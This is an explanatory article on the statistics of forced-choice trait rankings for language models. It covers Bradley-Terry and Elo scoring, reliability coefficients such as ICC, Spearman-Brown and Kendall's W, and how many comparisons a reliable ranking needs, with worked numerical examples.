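# Reliability statistics and sample sizes for language model trait rankings

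## How forced choices between traits become a ranking

A forced-choice trait test measures a language model's character by offering it two traits, such as *gentle* and *blunt*, and requiring it to pick one. Each such trial is called a comparison. After thousands of comparisons over many different pairs, the tester orders the traits from most to least often chosen, which gives the model's trait ranking. Developers who train a model towards a particular personality can use these rankings to see what the training changed, including traits they didn't intend to change.

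Before interpreting a ranking, researchers need to know whether the same test on the same model would produce the same order again, and reliability statistics address this. Psychologists developed most of these tools for human examinees. A language model is in some ways easier to test, since it can take a test ten thousand times without fatigue or memory of its earlier answers, but it is also harder because small changes in how the tester presents a question can change the answer.

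### One test in detail

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. Earlier work had found only a weak correlation between how models describe themselves and the personality that people perceive. So instead of asking the models to describe themselves, they measured how the models behaved when forced to choose between traits, both before and after training.

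Maiya and colleagues use a list of 144 single-word traits, from *remorseful* to *harmonious*. For each comparison they draw two traits at random and put them into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, as Choice 1 and Choice 2. They instruct the model to pick one, to answer in the manner of that trait for the whole conversation, and not to mention or justify the pick. The model then replies to a random message from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. A second language model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the reply and judges which of the two traits the model selected. Maiya and colleagues collect 25,000 of these judgements and convert them into Elo scores, a type of rating used in chess. *Opening the black box of character training* (Lambert, 2025), a co-author's account of the work for a wider public, compares the procedure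 to a tournament of head-to-head matches in which the chosen trait wins.

The model doesn't say which trait it chose, so each comparison records the trait that the judge recognised. If a model chooses *sarcastic* but writes a mild, friendly reply, the judge may well pick the other trait. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in a related test of which tasks models prefer. There, the model names its choice on the first line of its reply and then has to carry out the chosen task, so no judge is needed to identify the choice. This works less well for traits, because a bare statement of choice is close to the self-report that Maiya and colleagues wanted to avoid.

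Maiya and colleagues ran the test with three instructions. The model had to choose the trait it "would most like to adopt", the trait that "feels most like you", or a trait "randomly". They describe all three as prompt variations that measure the stability of the preferences, which is questionable for the last. A paraphrase should keep the meaning, but under "randomly" the model should have no preference. If a model followed that instruction perfectly, every trait would win about half of its comparisons and the order of the 144 traits would be due to chance. A low correlation between the "randomly" and "adopt" rankings is therefore expected if the model follows instructions, and it isn't evidence that the "adopt" ranking is unstable. A high correlation would be more interesting, since it would mean that the model favours certain traits even when instructed not to. The "randomly" condition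 is therefore useful as a contrast, but it should be left out of any average over paraphrases. Even "adopt" and "feels most like you" are doubtful paraphrases of each other, because people often want traits they don't have.

### From choices to scores

The simplest score for a trait would be its share of wins. With random pairs, though, one trait may happen to meet mostly popular opponents and another mostly unpopular ones. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each trait a single number, its Bradley-Terry score, and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters for the choice. Write a and b for the scores of traits A and B. The probability P that the model picks A over B is then

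P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

or, in the equivalent form that is easier to calculate with,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b.

The left-hand side is the log-odds that A wins, so a difference in scores is a difference in log-odds. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) also gives the model in multiplicative form, where each item has a positive strength (here p = exp(a) and q = exp(b)) and A wins with probability p / (p + q).

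A computer fits the scores by finding the 144 numbers that make the observed outcomes most probable. For each comparison, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the winner. It then adds up the logarithms and adjusts the scores until the sum stops rising. A trait that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so Wang and colleagues, like others, add a small penalty on extreme values.

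Elo scores are the same numbers on another scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates objects that language models designed, uses the conversion

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × a ≈ 1000 + 173.7 × a

so that one unit of log-odds is worth 173.7 Elo points and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The 1000 is a convention. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) starts from 1500 instead, and nothing changes, because only differences between scores have a meaning.

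Suppose a language model picks *gentle* over *blunt* in three comparisons out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, the log-odds are ln 3 = 1.099, and the Elo gap is 173.7 × 1.099 = 191 points. If the language model also picks *blunt* over *arrogant* at odds of 2 to 1, that gap is 120 points. The Bradley-Terry model adds the gaps and predicts that *gentle* leads *arrogant* by 311 points, which is odds of 6 to 1 or a probability of 86%, even if the language model never chose between those two.

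| Elo gap | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of picking the higher trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 3.45 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The assumption that gaps add in this way can fail. A model might pick *gentle* over *blunt*, *blunt* over *poetic*, and *poetic* over *gentle*. If these preferences are real, no set of three scores can represent the cycle, and the fit will give the three traits similar scores. Wang and colleagues measured how often three random items form a cycle and found that cycles were less common in more capable models. On one set of questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. The assumption therefore deserves a check especially in small models of the size that Maiya and colleagues tested.

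"Elo" can also refer to a different calculation, used in chess, that updates ratings after each game. The winner's rating rises by a fixed number K times the difference between the result and the predicted probability, and the loser's falls by the same amount. The final scores then depend on the order of the games, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) points out. For example, if two traits start at 1000 with K = 32 and each wins once against the other, the trait that won first finishes at 998.5 and the other at 1001.5, although their records are identical. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players because their strength changes over the years. The comparisons in a trait test have no meaningful order, so running updates only add noise, which a Bradley-Terry fit to all the data avoids.

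### True score, error and reliability

Scores will differ somewhat each time the test is run. Test theory therefore splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E, so that X = T + E. The true score is the average a trait would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the error is the difference between the score from one run and that average. "True" refers only to the long-run result of this test and doesn't imply that the test is good.

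Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)).

Reliability runs from 0, where all the differences between scores are noise, to 1, where a repetition would reproduce every score exactly. It depends as much on the variance of the true scores as on the variance of the error. An amount of error that barely lowers reliability when the true scores differ widely can make it very low when they are close together.

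People use the same data to produce two kinds of ranking. A trait ranking orders the traits within one model, while a model ranking orders several models on one trait, such as from most to least *supportive*. Public leaderboards are closer to model rankings. ValueArena, for example, fits a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to score a set of language models against one constitution, a written statement of desired character.

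Suppose the error in each score has a standard deviation of 20 Elo points. If the true scores of the 144 traits within a model have a standard deviation of 150 points, the reliability of the trait ranking is 150² / (150² + 20²) = 0.98. The same data can give a much less reliable ranking of several models on *supportive* alone. Most commercial assistants are probably quite supportive, so suppose their true scores on that trait have a standard deviation of only 20 points. The reliability of the model ranking is then 20² / (20² + 20²) = 0.50, which means half of the observed variance between the models is noise. In other cases, the model ranking is more reliable than the trait ranking. Versions of one model trained for different personas may differ by hundreds of points on *sarcastic*, while the untrained version has hardly any preferences, so its trait ranking is mostly due to chance.

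Establishing the reliability of one kind of ranking therefore doesn't establish it for the other. Agreement between models doesn't establish it either. The average correlation of 0.44 that Maiya and colleagues found between the trait rankings of their three untrained models depends on how alike the models are as well as how noisy the test is.

### Where the error comes from

At least eight things can make a score come out differently:

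- Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a gentle reply once and a blunt one the next time.
- The draw of pairs gives some traits stronger opponents than others, and if 25,000 comparisons fall evenly at random on the 10,296 possible pairs, about 900 pairs never come up.
- A paraphrase of the instruction can shift the choices even though it asks for the same thing.
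- Option order matters because many models favour a position: on one set of questions, six of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested had a lean of at least 200 Elo points, enough to turn an even choice into a 76% one.
- The judge can misread a reply, and between near-synonyms on the list such as *logical* and *rational* it has very little to go on.
- The topic of the user's message favours some traits, since a question about a spreadsheet leaves little room for being *mystical*.
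- Context, meaning the larger task around the choice, can move preferences much more than rewording does, as Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found when they had five models choose while writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post.
- A second training run on the same data, from a different random start, produces a slightly different model, which matters if the claim concerns a training method and not just one checkpoint, a saved version of a model.

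More comparisons reduce the error from random output, the draw of pairs and the mix of topics. They don't reduce the bias from using one judge for all 25,000 judgements or a single fixed wording, because that bias pushes the scores the same way on every run. If the tester repeats the test with the same judge and wording, their effect counts as part of the true score and the reliability looks excellent, but if the tester varies them, their effect counts as error and the reliability falls. Interpreting a reliability figure therefore requires knowing what changed between repetitions and what stayed fixed.

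### Reliable but wrong

Validity is separate from reliability. Scores are valid if they reflect the property the tester wants to measure. For example, if a model always picked Choice 1 and the tester listed each pair in alphabetical order, *abstract* would win all of its comparisons and *wise* would lose all of its comparisons. The ranking would be the same every time, so its reliability would be 1, but it would only reflect alphabetical order.

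The judge can cause a subtler version of the problem. In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, GLM 4.5 Air was both the judge and the teacher that wrote the example replies used to train the three models. If it applies the word *gentle* in an unusual way, the trained models learn that usage and the judge then scores it favorably. The score for *gentle* would rise in every repetition, perhaps well beyond any change that a human reader would notice. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias and circularity, and suggest using human raters and a second judge.

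*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) studied how 24 models rank 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. It compared the order a model gives when choosing between two values in the abstract with the order implied by its choices in concrete dilemmas. When both sets of questions forced a choice, the correlation between the two orders was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the abstract questions also allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends", the correlation rose to about 0.7. The models ran without random sampling, so either version should give almost the same rankings if repeated, and both would have passed a test of repeatability. The higher correlation does not prove that the second version is the valid one, because its abstract ranking leaves out the neutral answers and so rests on fewer comparisons, in which the model's preference was clearer. But neutral answers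 made up at least 48% of the replies to the abstract questions in every model, which suggests that forced choice often produces a winner where the model has no clear preference. The trait test also lacks a neutral option, so a model that is indifferent between *tactical* and *strategic* must still choose one. If the same irrelevant factor decides that choice each time, the ranking will still be reliable.

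## Four reliability coefficients and how they relate

Reliability can't be computed directly, because the true scores are unknown. Testers instead repeat a measurement and use the disagreement to estimate how much error each score contains. The usual coefficients are the test-retest correlation, split-half reliability, the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Kendall's W. They need different data and can give quite different numbers for the same model. For rankings, though, simple formulas connect them, so a reader who has one can often work out the others.

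Suppose a tester runs a small trait test, with only five traits, three times on the same model. These are the resulting ranks, where 1 is the trait that the model chose most often:

| Trait | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gentle* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| *logical* | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| *poetic* | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| *blunt* | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| *arrogant* | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

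In every run, the top three traits rank above *blunt* and *arrogant*, but the order within each group changes. All the coefficients below can be computed from this table.

### Test-retest correlation

A test-retest correlation compares the scores from two separate runs and estimates how well one run predicts the next. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) reserves the term for independent runs with the same prompt and settings. Consistency across different wordings of a prompt is called parallel-forms reliability, and a high value for one coefficient doesn't imply a high value for the other.

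If X and Y are the traits' scores in the two runs, the Pearson correlation is

r = cov(X, Y) / (sd(X) × sd(Y)),

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. To see why this estimates reliability, write X = T + E and Y = T + F, with the same true scores T and separate errors E and F. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, the two runs have only T in common, so their covariance is var(T). If the runs are also equally noisy, the denominator is var(T) + var(E). The correlation is then var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)), which is the definition of reliability. Readers who learned to square a correlation to get a share of variance shouldn't do so here. A test-retest correlation of 0.80 already means that 80% of the variance is true.

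The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. When no traits tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of traits and d is the difference between a trait's two ranks. Between runs 1 and 2 *poetic* keeps its place and the other four traits each move by one, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. Runs 1 and 3 give 0.90 and runs 2 and 3 give 0.60, for a mean of 0.767.

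The Pearson and Spearman correlations can disagree badly. Suppose five traits score 1010, 1005, 1000, 995 and 990 Elo points, and a sixth, *malicious*, scores 500. In a second run, the order of the first five is reversed, with the same set of scores, and *malicious* stays at 500. The Pearson correlation between the runs is 0.998 and the Spearman correlation is −0.14. Both are correct, because the test very reliably separates *malicious* from the other five traits but can't order those five. With 144 traits, many of them bunched in the middle and a few far below the rest, a tester should report both correlations.

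Neither version detects a change of scale. If every gap between traits shrinks by half in the second run, for instance because the judge misreads more replies and pushes all the win rates towards 50%, both correlations stay at 1, but odds of 10 to 1 between two traits fall to about 3 to 1. A tester who cares about the size of preferences and not just their order should therefore also compare the standard deviations of the two sets of scores.

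A test-retest correlation needs two complete, separate runs. Lin warns that custom software between the researcher and the model may store replies and return them when a prompt is repeated. The second run would then be a copy of the first, and the correlation would be 1 but meaningless.

### Split-half reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

A tester who has only one run can split its comparisons at random into two halves, fit scores separately in each half and correlate the two sets of scores. The 25,000 judgements that Maiya and colleagues collect for one model would give halves of 12,500, and each of the 144 traits would appear about 174 times in each half. The correlation estimates how much the scores depend on which comparisons were drawn.

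The correlation between the halves understates the reliability of the full data, because each half has only half the comparisons. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the correction in 1910. It starts from what averaging does. The average of k equally good measurements has the same true score as each of them, but its error variance is only var(E) / k. Write r for the reliability of a single measurement and R for that of the average. Then

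R = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E) / k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For two halves, k is 2 and the formula becomes 2r / (1 + r). If runs 1 and 2 in the example were two halves of one data set, their correlation of 0.80 would give a split-half reliability of 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.889. A correlation of 0.50 would give 0.667.

Turned round, the formula gives the amount of data that a target requires:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R)).

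To raise reliability from the mean single-run value of 0.767 to 0.95, a tester would need k = 5.8, which means averaging six runs. The same calculation works for fractional values of k, so it also gives the reliability of a test with half the comparisons.

A single random split can give a coefficient that is too high or too low by chance, so it's better to draw a few hundred splits and average the results. If the same user message produced several comparisons, they should all go into one half, since otherwise the topic pushes both halves in the same direction and the coefficient comes out too high. Both halves come from one run, so they share the same date, wording, judge and model version. Lin considers silent updates by the provider the greatest threat to reproducing a result at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random sampling. An update between two runs lowers the test-retest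 correlation, but splitting either run wouldn't reveal it.

### The intraclass correlation

A correlation takes two runs at a time. The ICC handles any number together by dividing the variance of all the scores into parts. It estimates what share of the variance in a score comes from the traits, and it needs a table like the one above, with a row for each trait and a column for each run. With n traits and m runs, the calculation uses these quantities:

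- MT is m times the variance of the traits' averages.
- MR is n times the variance of the runs' averages.
- ME is the sum of squares left over after subtracting the trait and run effects, divided by (n − 1) × (m − 1).
- MW is the average variance of a trait's scores around that trait's own mean, so it mixes run effects with leftover error.

In the example MT = 6.333, MR = 0, ME = 0.583 and MW = 0.467. The main forms of the ICC for a single run are

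one-way ICC, or ICC(1) = (MT − MW) / (MT + (m − 1) × MW)

consistency = (MT − ME) / (MT + (m − 1) × ME)

absolute agreement = (MT − ME) / (MT + (m − 1) × ME + m × (MR − ME) / n).

*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), a standard reference for these formulas, covers studies in which several judges rate the same people or objects. In a trait test, each run corresponds to a judge and each trait to a person or object being rated. Shrout and Fleiss base the choice of formula on whether the same judges rated everything, whether differences in the judges' overall rating levels matter, and whether the final score will come from one judge or from an average.

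The one-way form is for studies in which each trait has its own set of judges, such as three drawn at random from a pool of twenty. Most trait tests measure every trait in every run. For these tests, the one-way form counts differences between whole runs as error, even when those differences don't matter.

Absolute agreement counts differences between raters' average scores as error, while consistency ignores them. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, four judges rate six targets, and the most generous judge averages 7.7 while the strictest averages 2.5. The judges order the targets in roughly the same way, so consistency is 0.71. Agreement is only 0.29, because a target's score depends heavily on who rated it.

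The same thing can happen in a model ranking. Suppose three models score 1200, 1240 and 1280 on *supportive* under one instruction, and a paraphrase raises every score by 80 points. The order and the gaps stay the same, so consistency is 1, but agreement is 0.33 and the one-way ICC is 0. Consistency is the right figure if the tester always compares models under the same instruction. If someone compares one model's score from this month with another's from last year, under a different instruction, the 80 points could easily exceed the difference between the models, and only the agreement form includes that shift.

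| Data | One-way | Absolute agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrout and Fleiss's ratings, one judge | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The same ratings, average of four judges | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Three models, scores shifted by 80 points, one run | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Five traits in three runs, ranks, one run | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Consistency is normally the highest of the three, but not in the last row. Ranks from 1 to 5 average 3 in every run, so MR is always 0. The agreement formula allows for the runs' averages to vary a little by chance. When they can't, its last term turns negative and raises the result. The one-way form is too high for a similar reason. The consistency value of 0.767 is the correct one for ranks. Consistency also suits Bradley-Terry or Elo scores within one model if the tester centres every fit on the same average.

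Statisticians disagree about which form of the intraclass correlation to prefer. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, advise absolute agreement for every test-retest study. Shrout and Fleiss thought such a blanket rule misleading, because a consistently strict judge does no harm in a study where that judge makes all the ratings and only correlations are of interest. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, reported that the measurement literature had reached no consensus on the formula for test-retest studies. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, offer the most practical solution, which is to calculate all three single-score forms. If the values are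 nearly equal, there is no systematic shift and the choice hardly matters. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there is a shift and the one-way value is misleading. This is good advice for model rankings, but it adds nothing for ranks within one model, because a shift is impossible there.

Papers also use different names for the same calculation. Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, following McGraw and Wong's 1996 classification, while Shrout and Fleiss list six. Several of the ten share a formula and differ only in whether the researcher wants to generalise to other judges or is interested only in the judges studied. If a paper reports just "ICC = 0.85", readers can't tell which form it used.

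### One run or the average of several

The guess matters most when it is between single scores and averages. The average forms of the ICC give the reliability of the mean over all m runs, and the formula for consistency is (MT − ME) / MT. In the example this gives 5.75 / 6.333 = 0.908, compared with 0.767 for one run. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result: 3 × 0.767 / (1 + 2 × 0.767) = 0.908. It also works on Shrout and Fleiss's ratings, where the reliability is 0.71 for one judge and 0.91 for the mean of four.

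With many raters, the single-rater and average ICCs can differ widely. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a paper on recordings that listeners rated, reports a one-way ICC of 0.751 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that increase takes a few dozen raters. Both numbers are legitimate, but only 0.751 applies to someone who plans to use one listener. For a trait ranking, the right ICC is the one that matches the published scores. That is the three-run ICC if a developer publishes the average of three runs, and the single-run ICC if the developer ran the test three times to check it but will test each new checkpoint once. Published studies of models can involve either kind of score. For example, in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires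 to nine models five times each and found high ICCs and test-retest correlations for most of them.

A more serious weakness of the average forms is that they approach 1 as the number of runs or judges grows, provided that the judges agree at all, even if they agree only because they share a bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that language models and people gave the same answers in eight Indian languages. For how natural the language was, the average correlation was 0.356 between pairs of the five model judges and 0.357 between pairs of the three human raters, but only 0.207 between a model and a human. The correlation with the mean of two human raters rose from about 0.25 for one model to about 0.38 for the average of five, and the paper's extrapolation to an unlimited number of models levels off near 0.40. A single human's correlation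 with the same mean was about 0.43. (The paper reports angles, converted here to correlations.) So a trait ranking from a panel of judge models could have an averaged ICC close to 1 and still differ noticeably from what people would see in the replies.

Researchers should also report how uncertain the ICC is. Shrout and Fleiss's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.97 for the example's single-run consistency of 0.767. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which ranks aren't, so this is only a rough guide. But the interval runs from poor to excellent reliability, so five traits and three runs are too few to tell which the test has. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. A list of 144 traits meets the requirement on subjects, but rankings of models rarely do because few studies compare 30 models.

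### Kendall's W

Kendall's W measures the agreement among any number of rankings. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced it in 1939, in *The Problem of m Rankings*. W requires only ranks, so it is convenient for comparing runs whose scores are on different scales. The same calculation works for rankings from different paraphrases or contexts.

The idea is that if rankings agree, the sums of ranks lie far apart, and if they don't, the high and low ranks cancel and the sums bunch together. Let S be the sum of squared deviations of the rank sums from their average. Then

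W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n)).

In the example the rank sums are 4, 6, 8, 13 and 14, with an average of 9, so S = 25 + 9 + 1 + 16 + 25 = 76. Three identical rankings would have given sums of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and S = 90, the largest possible value. W is the ratio of the two, 76 / 90 = 0.844. (Ties lower the maximum and need a corrected formula, but fitted scores rarely tie exactly.)

W is higher than the mean Spearman correlation of 0.767, although both come from the same ranks. To see how they relate, scale the ranks so that each ranking has a variance of 1. The variance of the sum of m rankings is then m, from the variances, plus m × (m − 1) × r̄, from the covariances, where r̄ is the mean Spearman correlation over all pairs. If all the rankings were identical, the variance of the sum would be m². W is the actual variance divided by this maximum, so

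W = (1 + (m − 1) × r̄) / m, and therefore r̄ = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1).

With W = 0.844 and m = 3 this gives (2.533 − 1) / 2 = 0.767, as it should.

The formula implies that W is near 1/m, not 0, when rankings are unrelated, because their mean correlation is near 0. Two unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.50, three give 0.33 and ten give 0.10. If two runs have a W of 0.5, their rankings are uncorrelated, and it is a mistake to report that they "agreed moderately". W reaches 0 only when the rank sums are all equal, which for two runs means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Values of W from different numbers of rankings also aren't comparable. A W of 0.55 corresponds to a mean correlation of 0.10 if it comes from two rankings and 0.50 if it comes from ten. Anyone who reports W should convert it to a mean correlation, or at least give m.

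Software usually prints a significance test next to W. The test statistic is m × (n − 1) × W, which in the example is 3 × 4 × 0.844 = 10.1, and a chi-square distribution with n − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.04. The approximation is poor for short lists, and the manual of the NAG library of numerical routines refers users to exact tables for up to seven objects. A small p-value only means that the rankings aren't completely unrelated, and with long lists even weak agreement can produce one. For 144 traits, a correlation of 0.17 between two runs is enough to pass the usual 5% threshold but too weak for the ranking to be useful.

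On ranks without ties, the single-run consistency ICC equals the mean Spearman correlation exactly. This is because all the rankings have the same mean and variance, so dividing up the variance amounts to averaging the correlations. The full set of results for the three runs is then:

| Coefficient | Value | Conversion from r̄ or W | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Spearman correlation, r̄ | 0.767 | (m × W − 1) / (m − 1) | one run |
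| Single-run ICC, consistency | 0.767 | equal to r̄ | one run |
| Three-run ICC, consistency | 0.908 | m × r̄ / (1 + (m − 1) × r̄), or r̄ / W | average of three runs |
| Kendall's W | 0.844 | (1 + (m − 1) × r̄) / m | agreement among the three rankings |

Split-half reliability is the average form for m = 2. The conversions hold for ranks. With Elo scores, the single-run ICC and the mean Pearson correlation are usually close, but they diverge when trait scores are more spread out in some runs than in others.

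### The spread of the true scores

All of these coefficients depend on the spread of the true scores, as reliability itself does. Dividing the top and bottom of its definition by var(T) gives

1 / (1 + (error SD / true SD)²),

so only the ratio of the two standard deviations counts. It is 0.50 when they are equal, 0.80 when the true scores spread twice as widely as the error, and 0.90 when they spread three times as widely.

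Mukherjee and colleagues computed an angle between each judge model's scores and the human scores, where 0° means a perfect correlation and 90° means none. They then split the items randomly in half 200 times and checked whether the judges came out in the same order in both halves. On a set of 405 answers to health questions, the orders of 40 judges in the two halves had a correlation of about 0. The order of five judges was more consistent on another benchmark of 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life, with correlations of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74 on its three scoring criteria.

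The health measurements were no noisier than the others. A judge's angle differed between halves by 2.2° on average in the health set and by 2.3° to 2.5° in the other. But the 40 judges' angles all lay between 85° and 90°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°. The 95% interval around a single judge's angle was 6.3° wide, which implies an error with a standard deviation of about 1.6° as well. Error of that size accounts for all the observed differences between the judges.

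This comparison is limited because the benchmarks use different questions and calculate the angles differently, and because a correlation over five judges is imprecise. However, the results within the second benchmark, where the judges and items stay the same, show the same pattern. On hallucinations, the criterion with the weakest repeatability, the best judge was only 2.3° better than the average judge, compared with 5.4° and 8.1° on the other two criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the 40 judges had a stable order when ranked by their plain correlation with the human scores, so only the ranking by angle was unreliable, not the judges or the health data. At the opposite extreme, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in *The LALA Benchmark*, ranging from untuned base models to the strongest commercial ones, and human experts and a model judge put them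 in almost the same order.

Reliability also depends on spread within a single trait ranking. In the earlier example with an error of 20 Elo points, the reliability over all 144 traits was 0.98. If the ten most chosen traits have a standard deviation of only 15 points, the reliability of their order is 15² / (15² + 20²) = 0.36. The coefficient has to come from the traits or models that a claim is about, so a developer who announces that *gentle* has overtaken *supportive* at the top of the list can't cite the 0.98 as evidence.

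### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers compare their coefficient with 0.70, 0.80 or 0.90 and call it acceptable, good or excellent. These thresholds owe much to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. In the 1978 edition, Nunnally accepted 0.70 for the early stages of research, thought 0.80 sufficient for most basic research, and wanted at least 0.90 for decisions about individual people. He based these thresholds on how serious an error would be in each setting, but later authors have mostly labelled the numbers without considering this.

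Papers also label ICC values differently, so an ICC of 0.78 can be "good", "excellent" or "considerable". Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.50 poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. They add that no standard values exist, and that researchers should apply the labels to the whole confidence interval rather than to the estimate. The SUBESCO paper cites Koo and Li for a different scale, on which everything from 0.75 upwards is excellent. *A systematic review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer* uses a third scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "considerable".

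The table below shows what different values of the coefficient mean in practice, assuming that the observed scores of a model's traits have a standard deviation of 150 Elo points. The last column gives the share of all trait pairs that change order from one run to the next. For normally distributed scores, this share is arccos(r) / π, with the angle in radians.

| Reliability of one run | Standard deviation of the error, in Elo points | Pairs that change order between two runs |
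|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 106 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 82 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 67 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 47 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 34 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 21 | 6% |

Even at a reliability of 0.90, which counts as good or excellent on most scales, about 1,500 of the 10,296 pairs would swap order in a second run, mostly pairs that were already close. That is reliable enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model leans towards kind or hostile traits, and 0.70 probably is too. But 0.90 is far too low to establish the exact order of neighbouring traits. Comparing two checkpoints takes more precision than describing one, because both sets of scores contain error.

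Reliability also matters when researchers correlate the rankings of different models, because noise pulls the correlation towards 0. To estimate the correlation without noise, they divide the observed value by the square root of the product of the two rankings' reliabilities. The average correlation between Maiya and colleagues' untrained models was 0.44. If each ranking had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected value would be 0.46, so noise would make little difference. With a reliability of 0.70, it would be 0.63, and the models would be considerably more alike than 0.44 suggests.

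A measurement can be precise enough to be useful even when its reliability coefficient is low. Mukherjee and colleagues couldn't rank their 40 judges by angle, but they could conclude that all 40 were far from the human raters, because an error of one or two degrees is small compared with a distance of 85°. Likewise, an untrained model's trait ranking may be unreliable even though its scores are precise enough to show that it has no strong preferences.

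## How many comparisons each trait needs

The number of comparisons a ranking needs depends on how much error each comparison leaves in a trait's score and how far apart the true scores are. The tester can calculate the error from the Bradley-Terry model before collecting any data. The spread of the true scores is harder to know in advance, and it affects the number of comparisons far more.

### The error in one score

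Suppose a model chooses between *gentle* and *blunt* n times and picks *gentle* with probability P each time. The observed share of wins has a variance of P × (1 − P) / n. The gap between the two scores is the log-odds of that share, and a small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1 / (P × (1 − P)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of this factor gives

variance of the gap = 1 / (n × P × (1 − P)).

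For an even choice, P × (1 − P) is 1/4, so the variance is 4/n and the standard error, its square root, is 2/√n.

In a full test, each trait is compared with many others. Each comparison adds P × (1 − P) to the statistical information about the trait's score, and the variance of the score is roughly 1 divided by the total information. If most choices are close to even, the total is about n/4 and the standard error is again 2/√n. The other traits' scores also contain errors, but these largely cancel across many traits.

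Maiya and colleagues collect 25,000 judgements for each model. Each judgement compares two of the 144 traits, so each trait appears 2 × 25,000 / 144 ≈ 347 times. The standard error of a trait's score is then 2/√347 ≈ 0.107 units of log-odds, or 18.6 Elo points. The error in the gap between two traits is larger by a factor of √2, about 26 points, so two traits need to be about 52 points apart before their gap passes the usual 95% threshold. Halving the error would take four times as many judgements, or 100,000, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judgements.

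These figures are a best case, because uneven choices carry less information. A comparison between traits 400 points apart, which the higher one wins 91% of the time, provides a third as much information as one between evenly matched traits. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 150 points and the tester pairs traits at random, the standard error is about 20 points for a trait in the middle of the list and about 26 for one 300 points above or below the middle. The traits at the top and bottom, which developers are most likely to report, therefore have the least certain scores.

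### From error to reliability

Write S for the standard deviation of the true scores in log-odds. With an error variance of 4/n, the definition of reliability becomes

R = S² / (S² + 4/n), and therefore n = 4 × R / (S² × (1 − R)).

If D is the same standard deviation in Elo points, the second formula is n = 120,700 × R / (D² × (1 − R)). The table gives the number of comparisons per trait.

| Standard deviation of true scores, in Elo points | Reliability 0.70 | Reliability 0.80 | Reliability 0.90 |
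|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 704 | 1,207 | 2,716 |
| 50 | 113 | 193 | 435 |
| 100 | 28 | 48 | 109 |
| 150 | 13 | 21 | 48 |

The numbers in the table apply when all choices are nearly even. They should be about 15% higher at a spread of 100 points and about a third higher at 150 points. The total number of comparisons in a test of 144 traits is 72 times the number per trait.

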